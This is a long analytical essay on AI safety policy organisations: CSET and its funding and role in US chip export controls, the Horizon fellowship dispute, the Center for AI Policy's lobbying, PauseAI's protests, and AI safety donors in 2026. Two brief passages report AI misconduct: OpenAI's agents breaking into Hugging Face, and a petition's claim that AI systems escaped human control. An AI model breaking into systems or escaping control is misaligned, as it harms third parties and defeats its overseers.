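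Open Philanthropy listed several risks in supporting the center, including that useful advice might not yet be possible and that drawing attention to AI might lead to harmful early regulation. It also said that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He left in 2021, and Murdick took over. That August, Open Philanthropy recommended another $38.9 million for the center.

### How the centre works

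The centre belongs to Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service, which supplies student researchers and has long-standing connections with the government. *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*, in the student newspaper The Hoya, reports that the centre relies on outside organisations for its funding. The later Open Philanthropy grants were for general support, so researchers could choose important topics without being tied to short-term projects, as Murdick said when CSET announced the 2021 increase.

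The centre hired data scientists, software engineers and translators as well as policy analysts. By the end of 2023 it had translated 510 documents, most of them Chinese, and published 192, according to CSET's *2023 Annual Report* (2023). The published translations include China's 14th Five-Year Plan. Officials who do not read Chinese can check such texts themselves instead of relying on summaries.

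A 2025 study shows how the centre combines these skills. Researchers collected nearly 3,000 contract awards for AI-related work by the Chinese military and identified the winning companies. They found that newer commercial suppliers were selling to the military alongside the traditional state-owned contractors. The Wall Street Journal was the first to report the findings, and the centre then held a conference where John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, gave the main speech.

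The centre tries to publish while officials are still deciding, whereas the Office of Technology Assessment usually took one or two years to complete a study. In February 2023 the centre published a report identifying more than 160 US investors in Chinese AI companies, while the government was debating limits on such investment. The centre says President Biden's later executive order reflected some of the report's recommendations. In 2023 it published more than 50 reports, gave over 300 briefings and began summarising some reports on a single page.

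The founding plan also included preparing staff and students for important government jobs. By 2021 former staff were working at the National Security Council, at the White House science office and in Congress, and current staff held fellowships in the executive and legislative branches. Someone who takes such a job already understands the research and can use it when a decision suddenly comes up. But these officials work for the president or a member of Congress, and outsiders rarely see what they contribute.

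### The other donors

Open Philanthropy supplied most of the money, although other foundations joined later:

| Date | Donor | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $55 million | Founding grant, over five years |
| January 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $8 million | General support |
| August 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $38.9 million | General support, over three years |
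| March 2022 | Hewlett Foundation | $3 million | AI and cybersecurity, over three years |
| October 2024 | Hewlett Foundation | $275,000 | The centre's work, for one year |

The March 2022 figure comes from the Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University*. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gave CSET $500,000 for its cybersecurity programme, and the Musk Foundation gave at least $1 million. The 2023 annual report groups donors by size of gift, and the ranges imply that Open Philanthropy had supplied between about 82 and 95 per cent of the total. That is a very high share from one funder, even compared with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

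### From chip papers to the White House

Factories that make advanced chips depend on machines from a few companies, mainly in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. The centre's early papers examined this supply chain for points where the United States and its allies could limit China's progress. Controlling the machines would make it harder for China to produce its own advanced chips, which developers need to train large AI models.

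Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023), an article in a socialist magazine, put together a sequence of events from public documents:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2020 | Carrick Flynn argues for tighter chip controls in a paper for the centre |
| September 2020 | Matheny asks the House Budget Committee for controls on chipmaking equipment, together with allies |
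| March 2021 | Saif Khan, who wrote several of the chip papers, calls for controls in Senate testimony |
| 2021 | Matheny takes senior White House posts in technology and national security |
| April 2021 | Khan becomes a director for technology and national security at the National Security Council |
| October 7, 2022 | The Commerce Department announces the new export controls |

The rules restricted China's access to advanced chips, the equipment for making them and parts for supercomputers. They also required Americans to get a licence before helping China develop advanced chips. *A Seismic Shift*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls the rules the most expansive export controls in decades.

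### How much of the policy came from the centre?

The papers, the testimony and the White House jobs are public, but Matheny and Khan's internal advice is not. Both held posts in which advising on such rules would have been normal, but how much they shaped the rules can only be inferred from their job titles and earlier opinions. Matheny had also left to run RAND by October 2022.

The centre makes a narrower claim than Jacobin does, saying that its work informed more than one administration's thinking about chipmaking equipment. It says that when the government also restricted the chips themselves, its researchers began to study whether China could still use them by renting them over the internet.

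The rules only partly matched the proposals. Both covered chipmaking equipment, but Matheny had asked for controls adopted jointly with allies, and the administration went ahead without public commitments from other countries, as Ambrose (2022) reports in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus*. This difference mattered because Dutch sales to China of advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, doubled between 2022 and 2023 and again the following year, according to Tech Policy Press' *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*.

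Others had been moving in the same direction for years, and controls on equipment were already in use before Flynn, Matheny and Khan argued for them. CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* identifies April 2018 as the decisive moment for China's leaders, when the United States imposed severe controls on the telecommunications company ZTE. The first Trump administration also penalised Huawei and the Chinese chipmakers Fujian Jinhua and SMIC (FAS's *Winning the Next Phase of the Chip War*). The most advanced lithography machines have been blocked from China since 2019, the year the centre opened.

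The rules also reflected a decision by Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. The National Security Commission on AI had recommended staying at least two generations ahead of China in chips. Sullivan rejected a fixed lead and wanted the largest possible. Sullivan, whom Ambrose calls an architect of the controls, publicly defended them as a high fence around a small number of technologies. The rules mention nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and surveillance, which had worried security officials long before the centre existed.

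The centre probably made the policy on China's chip industry more precise. It had studied which machines mattered and who sold them, and at least one of its specialists went to work in the White House at the right time. There is much less reason to think that the administration would have left the industry alone if the centre had not existed. An independent official's account of how the rules were drafted would be better evidence of the centre's influence than job titles are.

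### The Horizon fellowship and the 2023 reports

Open Philanthropy also paid for people to work in government offices and think tanks. It spent $2.87 million on the 2022 class of its Technology Policy Fellowship, which trained people in AI and biotechnology policy and helped them find full-time placements in Washington. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a new non-profit, then took over this work. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* describes Horizon's aim as creating a supply of public servants who understand technology. Its fellows spend one or two years in Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments or think tanks.

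In October 2023, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), an investigation in Politico, reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows, some of them involved in negotiations over how Congress would regulate AI. The centre was among the think tanks where Horizon fellows worked. Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

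The critics Bordelon cited had two main concerns about the network. Its fellows might direct Congress towards speculative disasters and away from harms AI was already causing. They might also favour companies with ties to Open Philanthropy, an early backer of OpenAI. The AI researcher Deborah Raji argued that requiring a government licence to build advanced AI would strengthen the market position of the few companies able to meet the requirements.

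Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that Horizon was a separate organisation. He said its founders had worked as consultants to Open Philanthropy when they started the fellowship, until they could set up their own legal entity and pay the fellows directly. He also denied that Open Philanthropy had a say in choosing, training or placing the fellows, according to *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, an article in the right-wing magazine The New American.

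CSET's *Funding Policy* addresses similar concerns. It says that the centre chooses what to study based on questions from policymakers and its own researchers, that staff must disclose conflicts of interest, and that the centre does not advocate for policies or lobby. CSET's researchers may still assess which actions would improve security. In practice, there is little difference between such assessments and advocacy, since Flynn and Khan both called for specific controls, but US tax law makes a similar distinction between recommending a policy and lobbying for a bill.

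Fortune (2023) went too far in calling the influence covert, since Open Philanthropy had published the size of its fellowship grant and advertised for applicants. Still, voters or a senator's colleagues might not have known who was paying a particular adviser. Levine's reply leaves part of the concern unanswered, because a donor does not need to choose the fellows if it funds an organisation whose founders already share its views. Horizon could have answered this objection better by raising money early from donors who disagreed with Open Philanthropy about AI.

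The centre's research gives less support to the charge that it focuses narrowly on distant disasters. Much of it concerns chips, military purchasing, immigration and training for technical jobs. Some of it also weakens the case for concentrating on computing power. The centre surveyed more than 400 AI researchers and reported that they saw talented people as the main resource for progress.

A few people thought the donors were too cautious. In *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, an EA Forum discussion, one commenter cited Holly Elmore, who campaigns to halt AI development. Elmore had written that many institutions avoided funding public campaigns for a pause because they could lose influence.

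### Did the centre make rivalry with China worse?

Jacobin's 2023 article instead accused "longtermists", people who give great weight to the interests of future generations, of quietly pushing the White House towards a new cold war. It said that, fearing what an authoritarian government might do with advanced AI, they had supported rules that damaged relations between two nuclear powers. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) repeated the charge and called this the most serious danger of the wider movement.

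The objection is awkward for Open Philanthropy because it resembles one of the donor's reasons for founding the centre. Open Philanthropy meant the original grant to make officials worry about accidents and arms races as well as superiority, but the policy most closely linked to the centre is an attempt to preserve American superiority. Emily Kilcrease, a former trade official, described the aim in the New York Times Magazine: "there are key tech areas that China should not advance in" (Palmer (2023), *‘An Act of War’*). The centre has also adopted the language of competition, calling its first spring symposium, in 2025, "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition".

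Supporters of the controls can answer that advanced chips help China design weapons and monitor its citizens, and that a larger American lead might give developers more time to make AI safe. In his Senate testimony, Khan also asked the United States to look for ways to cooperate with China and avoid "races to the bottom". Jacobin said this contradicted his call for controls, but the two can be combined, as when the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated arms treaties while restricting trade in military technology. Still, controls make cooperation harder to arrange, and China's foreign ministry accused the United States of using them to "wantonly hobble Chinese enterprises".

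Readers on the EA Forum took the dilemma seriously but disputed some of Jacobin's evidence. In *Linkpost*, one reader questioned whether Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who chaired the national commission on AI, was a longtermist, arguing that worrying about the dangers of AI did not make him one. This weakens the picture of a single coordinated group, though it does not change what Matheny and Khan said to Congress.

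A better defence is that the rivalry predates the centre. By 2018, China's leaders already treated chips as a matter of national security, and American officials of both parties wanted to restrict China's chip industry. The centre may have made the restrictions more effective, and to that extent it shares responsibility for their effect on relations. Its influence on how carefully officials think about AI accidents, which was the donor's original concern, is much harder to see.

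### The centre in 2025 and 2026

Toner became interim executive director on September 2, 2025, replacing Murdick (CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025)). She had been one of the OpenAI board members who briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023. She still held the interim title in April 2026, when she testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The centre had 63 full-time staff in 2023, and after her appointment Toner described leading a team of about 50.

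Its donors are changing as well. The large Open Philanthropy agreement was due to last through 2025, and CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) does not list Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, among that year's donors. The largest gifts, of at least $1 million each, came from Craig Falls, an individual donor, and Google.org, Google's charitable arm. Schmidt and the Hewlett Foundation each gave between $100,000 and $1 million. Apple gave less than $100,000 and the chip company Nvidia less than $15,000.

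Open Philanthropy's grants had averaged roughly $15 million a year over seven years. The published ranges do not show whether the new donors have replaced that sum. Their gifts make the centre less dependent on one donor but create a more direct conflict of interest, because Google develops AI and export controls restrict what Nvidia can sell to China. Nvidia's gift is too small to matter much to the budget, but Google's is large enough to require careful disclosure whenever the centre writes about AI regulation.

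The centre has kept its access to Congress under President Trump. In 2025 Toner testified to a House subcommittee on protecting trade secrets in AI, and Hannas testified to a Senate committee on how China obtains foreign technology. The centre also says its study of Chinese military contracts informed congressional oversight of chip exports. In October 2025 it formed an advisory board whose members include Alan Estevez, who ran the Commerce Department's export controls when the October 2022 rules came out. His experience is valuable to the centre, but he can no longer give an independent account of its influence on those rules.

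The centre's access to the White House is harder to judge. Owen Daniels, a researcher there, said that parts of the administration's AI plan were promising and matched the centre's earlier recommendations. Three of his colleagues publicly opposed a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI. The centre has avoided becoming a reliable ally or opponent of the administration, though its link to Open Philanthropy could still be used against it. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* renewed the criticism of Horizon during Trump's second term. Attacks on AI safety donors grew in 2026.

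In January 2026 the centre published a report from a workshop on using AI to automate AI research, where experts disagreed strongly about how far such automation could go. In August it published *Outpaced*, which recommends ways for the military to approve secure software faster. It is also building ATLAS, a tool to find emerging areas of research in large collections of scientific papers. In a strategic review during Toner's first months, the centre chose four priorities: comparing the American and Chinese technology industries, helping the US government use AI responsibly for national security, developing ATLAS, and studying the security and governance of the most advanced AI.

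## The Center for AI Policy and PauseAI

The Center for AI Policy and PauseAI began in 2023, with far less money than CSET and a much blunter message. The Center for AI Policy lobbied the US Congress for a law that would require developers of advanced AI to get a licence. It closed in 2025 when it ran out of money. PauseAI organises volunteers and protests in more than 15 countries to demand a halt to the development of more advanced AI. It spent less than $600,000 in its first three years, about as much as Open Philanthropy gave CSET every two weeks.

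### Four meetings a week

The Center for AI Policy was a 501(c)(4) group, which left it free to lobby. It wanted a law strong enough to meaningfully reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. Under its model bill, independent auditors would evaluate AI systems as part of licensing. The bill also covered the security of AI hardware, legal liability for harm and emergency powers for the government.

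The staff knew that Congress was unlikely to pass such a bill soon, so each year they also promoted smaller measures. In 2025 they concentrated on protecting whistleblowers, improving cybersecurity and making companies plan for the risks of their most advanced models, and they drafted a bill on each.

Jason Green-Lowe, the executive director, estimated that the average congressional aide had 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. His group held at least 406 meetings with aides in two years, or about four a week. It also gave eight briefings for more than 150 aides, on subjects ranging from education to cybersecurity. At a demonstration day, research teams from around the country showed aides examples of dangerous AI behaviour. Representative Bill Foster spoke there and later attended other events on AI safety.

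### Edits, endorsements and a letter

A former employee who wrote about the closure admitted that nobody really knew how much the group had achieved. Three congressional offices accepted its edits to their draft bills. The edits gave a safety office more powers, protected the financial independence of safety officials and gave new authority to agencies that could use it well. The employee did not name the bills, so outsiders cannot compare the texts. The edits would also have no legal effect unless the bills passed.

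The group publicly endorsed about a dozen bills. Three sponsors quoted it in their press releases, and it was the only organisation listed as endorsing a 2024 bill on screening DNA orders. Sponsors like to show that they have support, so these citations suggest that congressional offices found the group respectable, but they are weak evidence that it changed anyone's mind.

The clearest trace of its work is a letter from Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, to the heads of AI companies. The group had sent a questionnaire to candidates for Congress and endorsed two, including Kean, who promised to make AI safety a priority. In his letter, Kean asked pointed questions about the companies' voluntary security commitments, in language similar to the questionnaire's, but the letter did not oblige the companies to do anything. The former employee had every reason to list the group's best results,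 but listed no vote in Congress and no law.

### Why the money ran out

The group made serious mistakes. It hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. A restructuring solved only some of these problems. The staff disagreed about how to pursue the group's aims, and two members of the founding team left early. People who knew the donors told the former employee that these failings, more than any dislike of advocacy, explained why the group could not raise money.

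Donors were also cautious about advocacy groups in general, because a clumsy one can make AI a partisan issue or help pass a bad law that Congress never repeals, while a weak research project usually wastes only its own budget. Some also worried that a mediocre group would use up the little time that officials had for the subject. The former employee accepted the first concern but doubted the second, because an aide who becomes interested in AI safety may agree to more meetings, as Foster seems to have done.

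The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker that supports work on AI risk, did back the Center for AI Policy and several other lobbying groups. Open Philanthropy recommended a large grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had staff with more policymaking experience and also worked on AI's present harms. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, gave a fairly large grant to Encode, a youth advocacy group. These grants show that the major donors were willing to pay for some lobbying. The Center for AI Policy was less experienced than some of its rivals but also more outspoken about extinction, and donors seldom explain their refusals in public. Its hiring problems probably mattered more than its message, because they would have worried any donor.

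### How little money goes to advocacy

The former employee also estimated how much of the money for AI safety goes to advocacy. Less than 2 per cent of published grants went to direct advocacy, but the true share is probably higher because some donors do not publish their political grants. The former employee's best guess was 2.5 per cent of about $800 million a year, or $20 million.

This estimate is very rough. The employee thought the share could be anywhere from 1 to 15 per cent, and the total anywhere from $400 million to $2 billion, which gives a range of $4 million to $300 million. The estimate also depends on how advocacy is defined. The employee counted only lobbying and similar work. Under BlueDot Impact's broader definition, which includes policy recommendations, much of CSET's budget would count as advocacy.

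Counting people gives a less extreme result. Green-Lowe estimated that three people did research on AI governance for every one who did advocacy, and his former employee thought the ratio was closer to five to one. More than ten fellowships trained researchers. The employee knew of none that led directly to advocacy, although the Federation of American Scientists' fellowship comes close. The large donors employed about four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts, which may have made research proposals easier for them to judge.

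Tax law explains part of the gap. Foundations, donor-advised funds and company matching schemes often cannot give to 501(c)(4) groups, which puts about 38 per cent of American giving out of reach. The Center for AI Policy could have avoided this problem by becoming a charity, but it would then have faced a limit on its lobbying.

But Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, describes grassroots groups as very underfunded in both 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4) money. If charities are short of money too, tax law cannot fully explain the shortage. Gates founded a grassroots group and, like the former employee, wants donors to give more to such work. Still, even the top of the employee's range would leave advocacy with a small minority of the money.

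### PauseAI's volunteers

Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in 2023 on Discord, a platform for group chats. Volunteers, most of them new to campaigning, then set up groups in their own countries, handed out leaflets and wrote to politicians. Many early groups depended on one or two people, and some collapsed when those people moved away or became busy. PauseAI has reported more than 2,000 members on its Discord server but only about 100 volunteers.

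Maxime Fournes, a former AI engineer who had built up the French branch, took over as chief executive of PauseAI around the end of 2025. He replaced a leadership team of about 20 with a small paid staff. National branches now run their own campaigns but use the name under a licence that the central organisation can withdraw. About 200 people apply to volunteer each month. The French branch has more than 100 paying members, and the German one has briefed over 40 members of the federal parliament. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, a separate organisation.

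PauseAI wants a treaty that would stop companies everywhere from training more capable general-purpose AI until someone knows how to keep it under control. Other organisations draft the treaty texts, while PauseAI tries to show politicians that voters want a treaty. Its leaders often cite a conversation at their February 2026 conference in the European Parliament, in which Saskia Bricmont, a member of the parliament, agreed with them but said she needed more public support.

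That is one politician's remark, reported by an organisation with a stake in its being true, and asking for more public support can be a polite way to say no. But other people describe the same problem. The campaigners and researchers BlueDot Impact interviewed said that British politicians had little incentive to act, because most voters worried about AI but far fewer considered it a priority. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, makes the same point about the United States, Europe and Australia, where large majorities think AI is advancing dangerously fast but do not yet treat it as extremely important.

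The organisation has depended on one grant after another. In mid-2026 its leaders said they needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to grow as planned, and that their money would run out in October. The British branch costs about £100,000 a year. It was due to lose its funding from the central organisation at the end of June 2026, and by then an appeal to supporters had raised about £5,000.

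### The letter to Google DeepMind

PauseAI's best claim to have changed a company's behaviour comes from Britain. Google DeepMind had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises by AI companies. In August 2025 PauseAI's British branch published an open letter, signed by more than 60 British politicians, accusing the company of breaking them. Time magazine reported that Google DeepMind had not let the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examine Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release.

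A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The branch's review, *one year of pauseai uk*, notes the order of events but does not claim that the letter caused the change. A causal link is plausible, because the letter criticised a specific failure and Google did better with a later model. But the institute had its own reasons to ask for access, and Google may already have planned to grant it. Only someone inside Google or the institute could know whether the letter made a difference.

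The campaign also gave PauseAI useful contacts. The branch proposed a parliamentary debate on AI safety, which was held in December 2025. It sent a memo to every member of the House of Commons and drafted some of the speeches. Several members who had signed the letter spoke. The branch has since used these contacts to seek amendments to a cybersecurity bill, including one under which the institute would be told about cyberattacks that use AI in new ways.

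None of this directly brought a pause closer. A company that lets the government test its model can still release it and start training the next one. PauseAI's most credible success came from asking a company to keep an existing promise, a far smaller request than a pause.

### The case against a mass movement

In his September 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Anton Leicht urged donors and expert groups to stay away from efforts like PauseAI's. He thought AI safety already had genuine public sympathy and respected experts, and that a movement would put both at risk.

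Public support impresses politicians when it looks spontaneous. A senator who hears from 5,000 worried people cares less about their votes than about the millions who may silently agree. In 2025, 99 senators voted against a proposed ban on state AI laws, partly because they believed the opposition to it was real. Leicht argued that the senators would have been easier to sway if the ban's supporters could have shown that AI safety donors had organised the calls against it. Officials might then dismiss even people who had called on their own initiative.

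He also expected the founders to lose control of the movement. Few people will march because of a technical argument about losing control of AI, so organisers have to recruit people worried about jobs, the environment or the power of large companies, who may then pull the movement towards their own concerns. The best safety policy also keeps changing with the technology. A movement formed to stop AI at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would soon have been defending an obsolete limit. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because they had a count of deaths, but nobody can tell whether the risk of an AI catastrophe has fallen.

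Leicht preferred separate groups with narrower causes, such as artists concerned about copyright. He praised Encode for combining its youth campaigning with legislation on child sexual abuse material.

### The organisers' answer

PauseAI's leaders reply that good private arguments have already failed. A politician who accepts an expert's warning still has to offend a growing industry and get ahead of cautious colleagues to act on it. Letters from voters make that choice easier. The letters do not need to be well argued, because experts supply the argument and their purpose is to show how many people care.

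The leaders have also tried to prevent the drift that Leicht predicts. Putting the demand in the organisation's name makes it hard to drop, and the central organisation can take the name away from a branch that abandons the demand. The word "pause" also specifies no limit that could become outdated. But this makes the demand vague, so a politician could respond with a weak law and claim to have listened.

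Some campaigners doubt that people with such different worries can work together. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer for its article *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would be overwhelmed by passionate people who misunderstood the problem. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, thought experts underestimated the public. She said the climate movement could include many kinds of groups because they agreed on an overall goal, but was unsure whether critics of AI could do the same.

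### The threat against OpenAI

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of a threat an activist had allegedly made. Transformer reports that the activist was said to be a senior member of Stop AI, a group that opposes developing superintelligent AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both issued statements condemning violence.

PauseAI bans its members from any illegal activity and says it will publicly reject anyone who advocates violence. Its leaders think that they could recover from most mistakes, but that an association with violence would be catastrophic unless they responded quickly. PauseAI's rules do not apply to outsiders, and many readers of a news story would not know the difference between Stop AI and PauseAI. Researchers have run experiments on whether radical groups help or harm moderate ones.

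The incident does not seem to have made everyone avoid PauseAI. Three months later Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard textbook on AI, gave the main speech at its conference in the European Parliament, which eight members of the parliament attended. In March 2026 PauseAI appeared among the supporters of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), alongside the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Future of Life Institute. This evidence is incomplete, because organisations that avoided PauseAI over the threat would have had no reason to announce it. But it counts against Leicht's prediction that protesters would discredit everyone near them.

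### Protests by late 2026

Attendance at protests has grown, but very unevenly. The 2026 figures for autumn and winter come from Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) and Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*:

| Date | Protest | Attendance |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | PauseAI UK's largest protest up to then | Fewer than 50 |
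| February 2026 | London march by PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others | About 300 |
| September 17, 2026 | Rally at a technology conference in San Francisco | About two dozen |
| October 20, 2026 | Rally at OpenAI in San Francisco, one of many across the US | About two dozen |
| November 21, 2026 | PauseAI rally | About 1,000 |
| December 5, 2026 | London march by Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug | Hundreds |

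The British branch says that attendance at its protests doubles roughly every seven months. At that rate, the 300 marchers of February would have become about 730 by late November, so PauseAI's rally exceeded the projection. But the branch imagines a march of a million people that forces the prime minister to open negotiations. Growing from 1,000 to a million takes ten doublings, which would take until autumn 2032. A reader of *one year of pauseai uk* did a similar calculation for the 10,000 dedicated volunteers the branch hopes for and also got about six years. PauseAI's leaders fear that this would be too late. They are relying on a sudden surge after an AI disaster, which is possible but which they cannot plan.

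Two rallies in San Francisco drew only about two dozen people each, though more people work on AI there than almost anywhere else. Elmore has said that people who really understand AI safety tend not to like protesting. Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026) reports that in Germany, too, many people worry about AI but few protest.

### Did the movement escape its founders?

Leicht was largely right that other causes would come to dominate. The October rally at OpenAI was part of a walkout that a new group, Irreplaceable, organised in 50 US cities and college campuses. Climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and trade unions founded the group in August 2026. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners including National Nurses United, the climate group Sunrise Movement and Food & Water Watch, as well as Stop the AI Race and other groups worried about extinction.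 Some signs outside OpenAI were about data centres' water use, which Nguyen had given as an example of where the two sides disagree.

The same thing happened in London. Pull the Plug supplied about half of the marchers in February, and PauseAI thought the two groups had worked well together. For the December march, Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* complained of misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage. It called for democratic control of AI and did not mention extinction or a pause.

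But these groups did not take over PauseAI, which held its own, apparently larger rally two weeks earlier. PauseAI's central demand has also spread. Irreplaceable wants to freeze AI development. *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), a petition from the general campaign group WeMove Europe, asks the EU to lead efforts towards a temporary pause. Its main argument is that AI systems had escaped human control three times in a few weeks, so AI accidents may have influenced the petition more than PauseAI did.

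Critics have also made the accusation that Leicht foresaw. Welborn's (2026) article on a conservative American website, *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, mocked a small protest. There are fewer signs that such attacks have made governments less willing to listen. In October 2026 the US government's new Super Intelligence Force ordered a report on AI risks, including loss of control of models. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report this in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, and add that election groups favouring AI safety had become a major source of campaign money.

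Protests have not obviously damaged the experts' standing either. In September, campaigners gathered at Downing Street after a researcher at the AI company Anthropic put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026). The protesters relied on his credibility as an expert, and there is little sign that this reduced it.

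The fear of making AI a partisan issue may have been exaggerated too. *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026) argues that partisan support does little harm to a cause that is already popular. For example, President Trump retreated on tariffs under fierce criticism from his opponents because the tariffs were unpopular. The argument is weaker for a complete halt to AI development than for regulation in general, since a halt would cost much more and voters have thought about it less.

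The organisers have better evidence than Leicht that public demand matters, but little evidence that they created it. Accidents, data centres and fears about jobs would have made AI a political issue without PauseAI. Its volunteers may have helped turn some of that unease into a specific demand, which no government has yet agreed to.

The Center for AI Policy closed before most of this happened. Its staff had spent two years getting to know congressional aides, much as Carter and Perry had with Nunn and Lugar before 1991, but the group no longer existed when voters began to press Congress about AI. One of the former employee's last jobs there was to collect the group's internal documents for anyone who wanted to start a successor.

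## AI safety donors and the 2026 US elections

A year after the Center for AI Policy closed, political money for AI safety was much easier to find. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the 2026 US elections by mid-October. Their main opponent was Leading the Future, a network of Super PACs that began with more than $100 million from technology investors and the president of OpenAI. The safety side also took money from an AI company, Anthropic, and its chief executive. Critics accused supposedly independent groups of serving Anthropic's interests.

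### Coefficient Giving and other donors

Coefficient Giving mainly distributes money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. AI is only part of what it supports. It has promised global health programmes $4.5 billion from 2026 to 2028 (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). The $1 billion for 2026 alone is more than the $800 million a year that a former Center for AI Policy employee estimated as the total given to AI safety.

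Its share of AI safety funding is uncertain because the employee's total was very rough. Its importance to particular organisations is clearer. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and CSET, for example, both came to rely on it for most of their money.

Some organisations have found a wider range of donors. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, secured commitments of over $30 million in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and CSET among its main supporters. Having several funders protects FAR.AI if one withdraws, but the four are not fully independent, because CSET itself relies on Coefficient Giving. The donors' fortunes may also rise and fall together. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, the Skype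 co-founder whose money supports the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both have much of their wealth invested in AI.

### Fortunes made in AI

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The company has pledged 5 per cent of its shares, worth $75 billion at that valuation, to a public benefit fund. Its seven founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their shares.

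Staff also have money to give. Olson's *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026) reports that Anthropic matched early employees' donations three to one, so someone who gave $100,000 directed $400,000 to charity in total. The foundation that controls OpenAI owns 26 per cent of the company, a stake Olson values at about $130 billion. The stake is worth about twice that if OpenAI is worth close to $1 trillion, the figure in Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

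Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects this wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, notes that this is a projection and that nobody has committed the money. If AI safety received 2 per cent of it, that would be another $800 million a year, enough to double the field by the former employee's estimate.

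Much of the money could go elsewhere. Anthropic has mentioned AI's effects on jobs as one possible use of its fund, and says the fund's shares will not pay for lobbying or political giving. That promise does not cover founders' and employees' own money.

### A watchdog with a $36 million grant

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to investigate. One was Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit that is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, as Stan reports. The grant gives Redwood some independence, because Redwood has less to lose by offending OpenAI than a consultancy that depends on corporate contracts.

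But the grant is also connected to the industry. Coefficient Giving has investments in AI and has promised future equity from them to a malaria charity, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). If AI shares rise, Coefficient Giving can pay for more investigators. If they collapse, Redwood may have to look for new donors just when AI company staff and the OpenAI Foundation have less to give. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of advanced AI is coming to depend on the companies' valuations.

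None of this shows that Redwood treated OpenAI leniently. One report on one security failure would hardly change the value of a large foundation's investments, and a donor with shares in a competitor might even welcome harsh findings. The greater danger is that many watchdogs could lose their funding at once. Chen asks how likely it is that Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading companies will lose about 80 per cent of their value within two years. A commenter cited an estimate of 10 per cent from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Such a fall would cut Anthropic's pledge from $75 billion to $15 billion. Ted Turner's pledge to the Nuclear Threat Initiative lost value on a similar scale.

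Another comment suggested that this might not matter, because money for AI safety would be worth much less if the companies crashed. That makes sense if they crash because the technology has stalled. But Chen points out that a government might instead shut down Anthropic in favour of a competitor. The technology would then be as dangerous as before, and many of the people funding research on it would have lost their fortunes.

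### Leading the Future and its opponents

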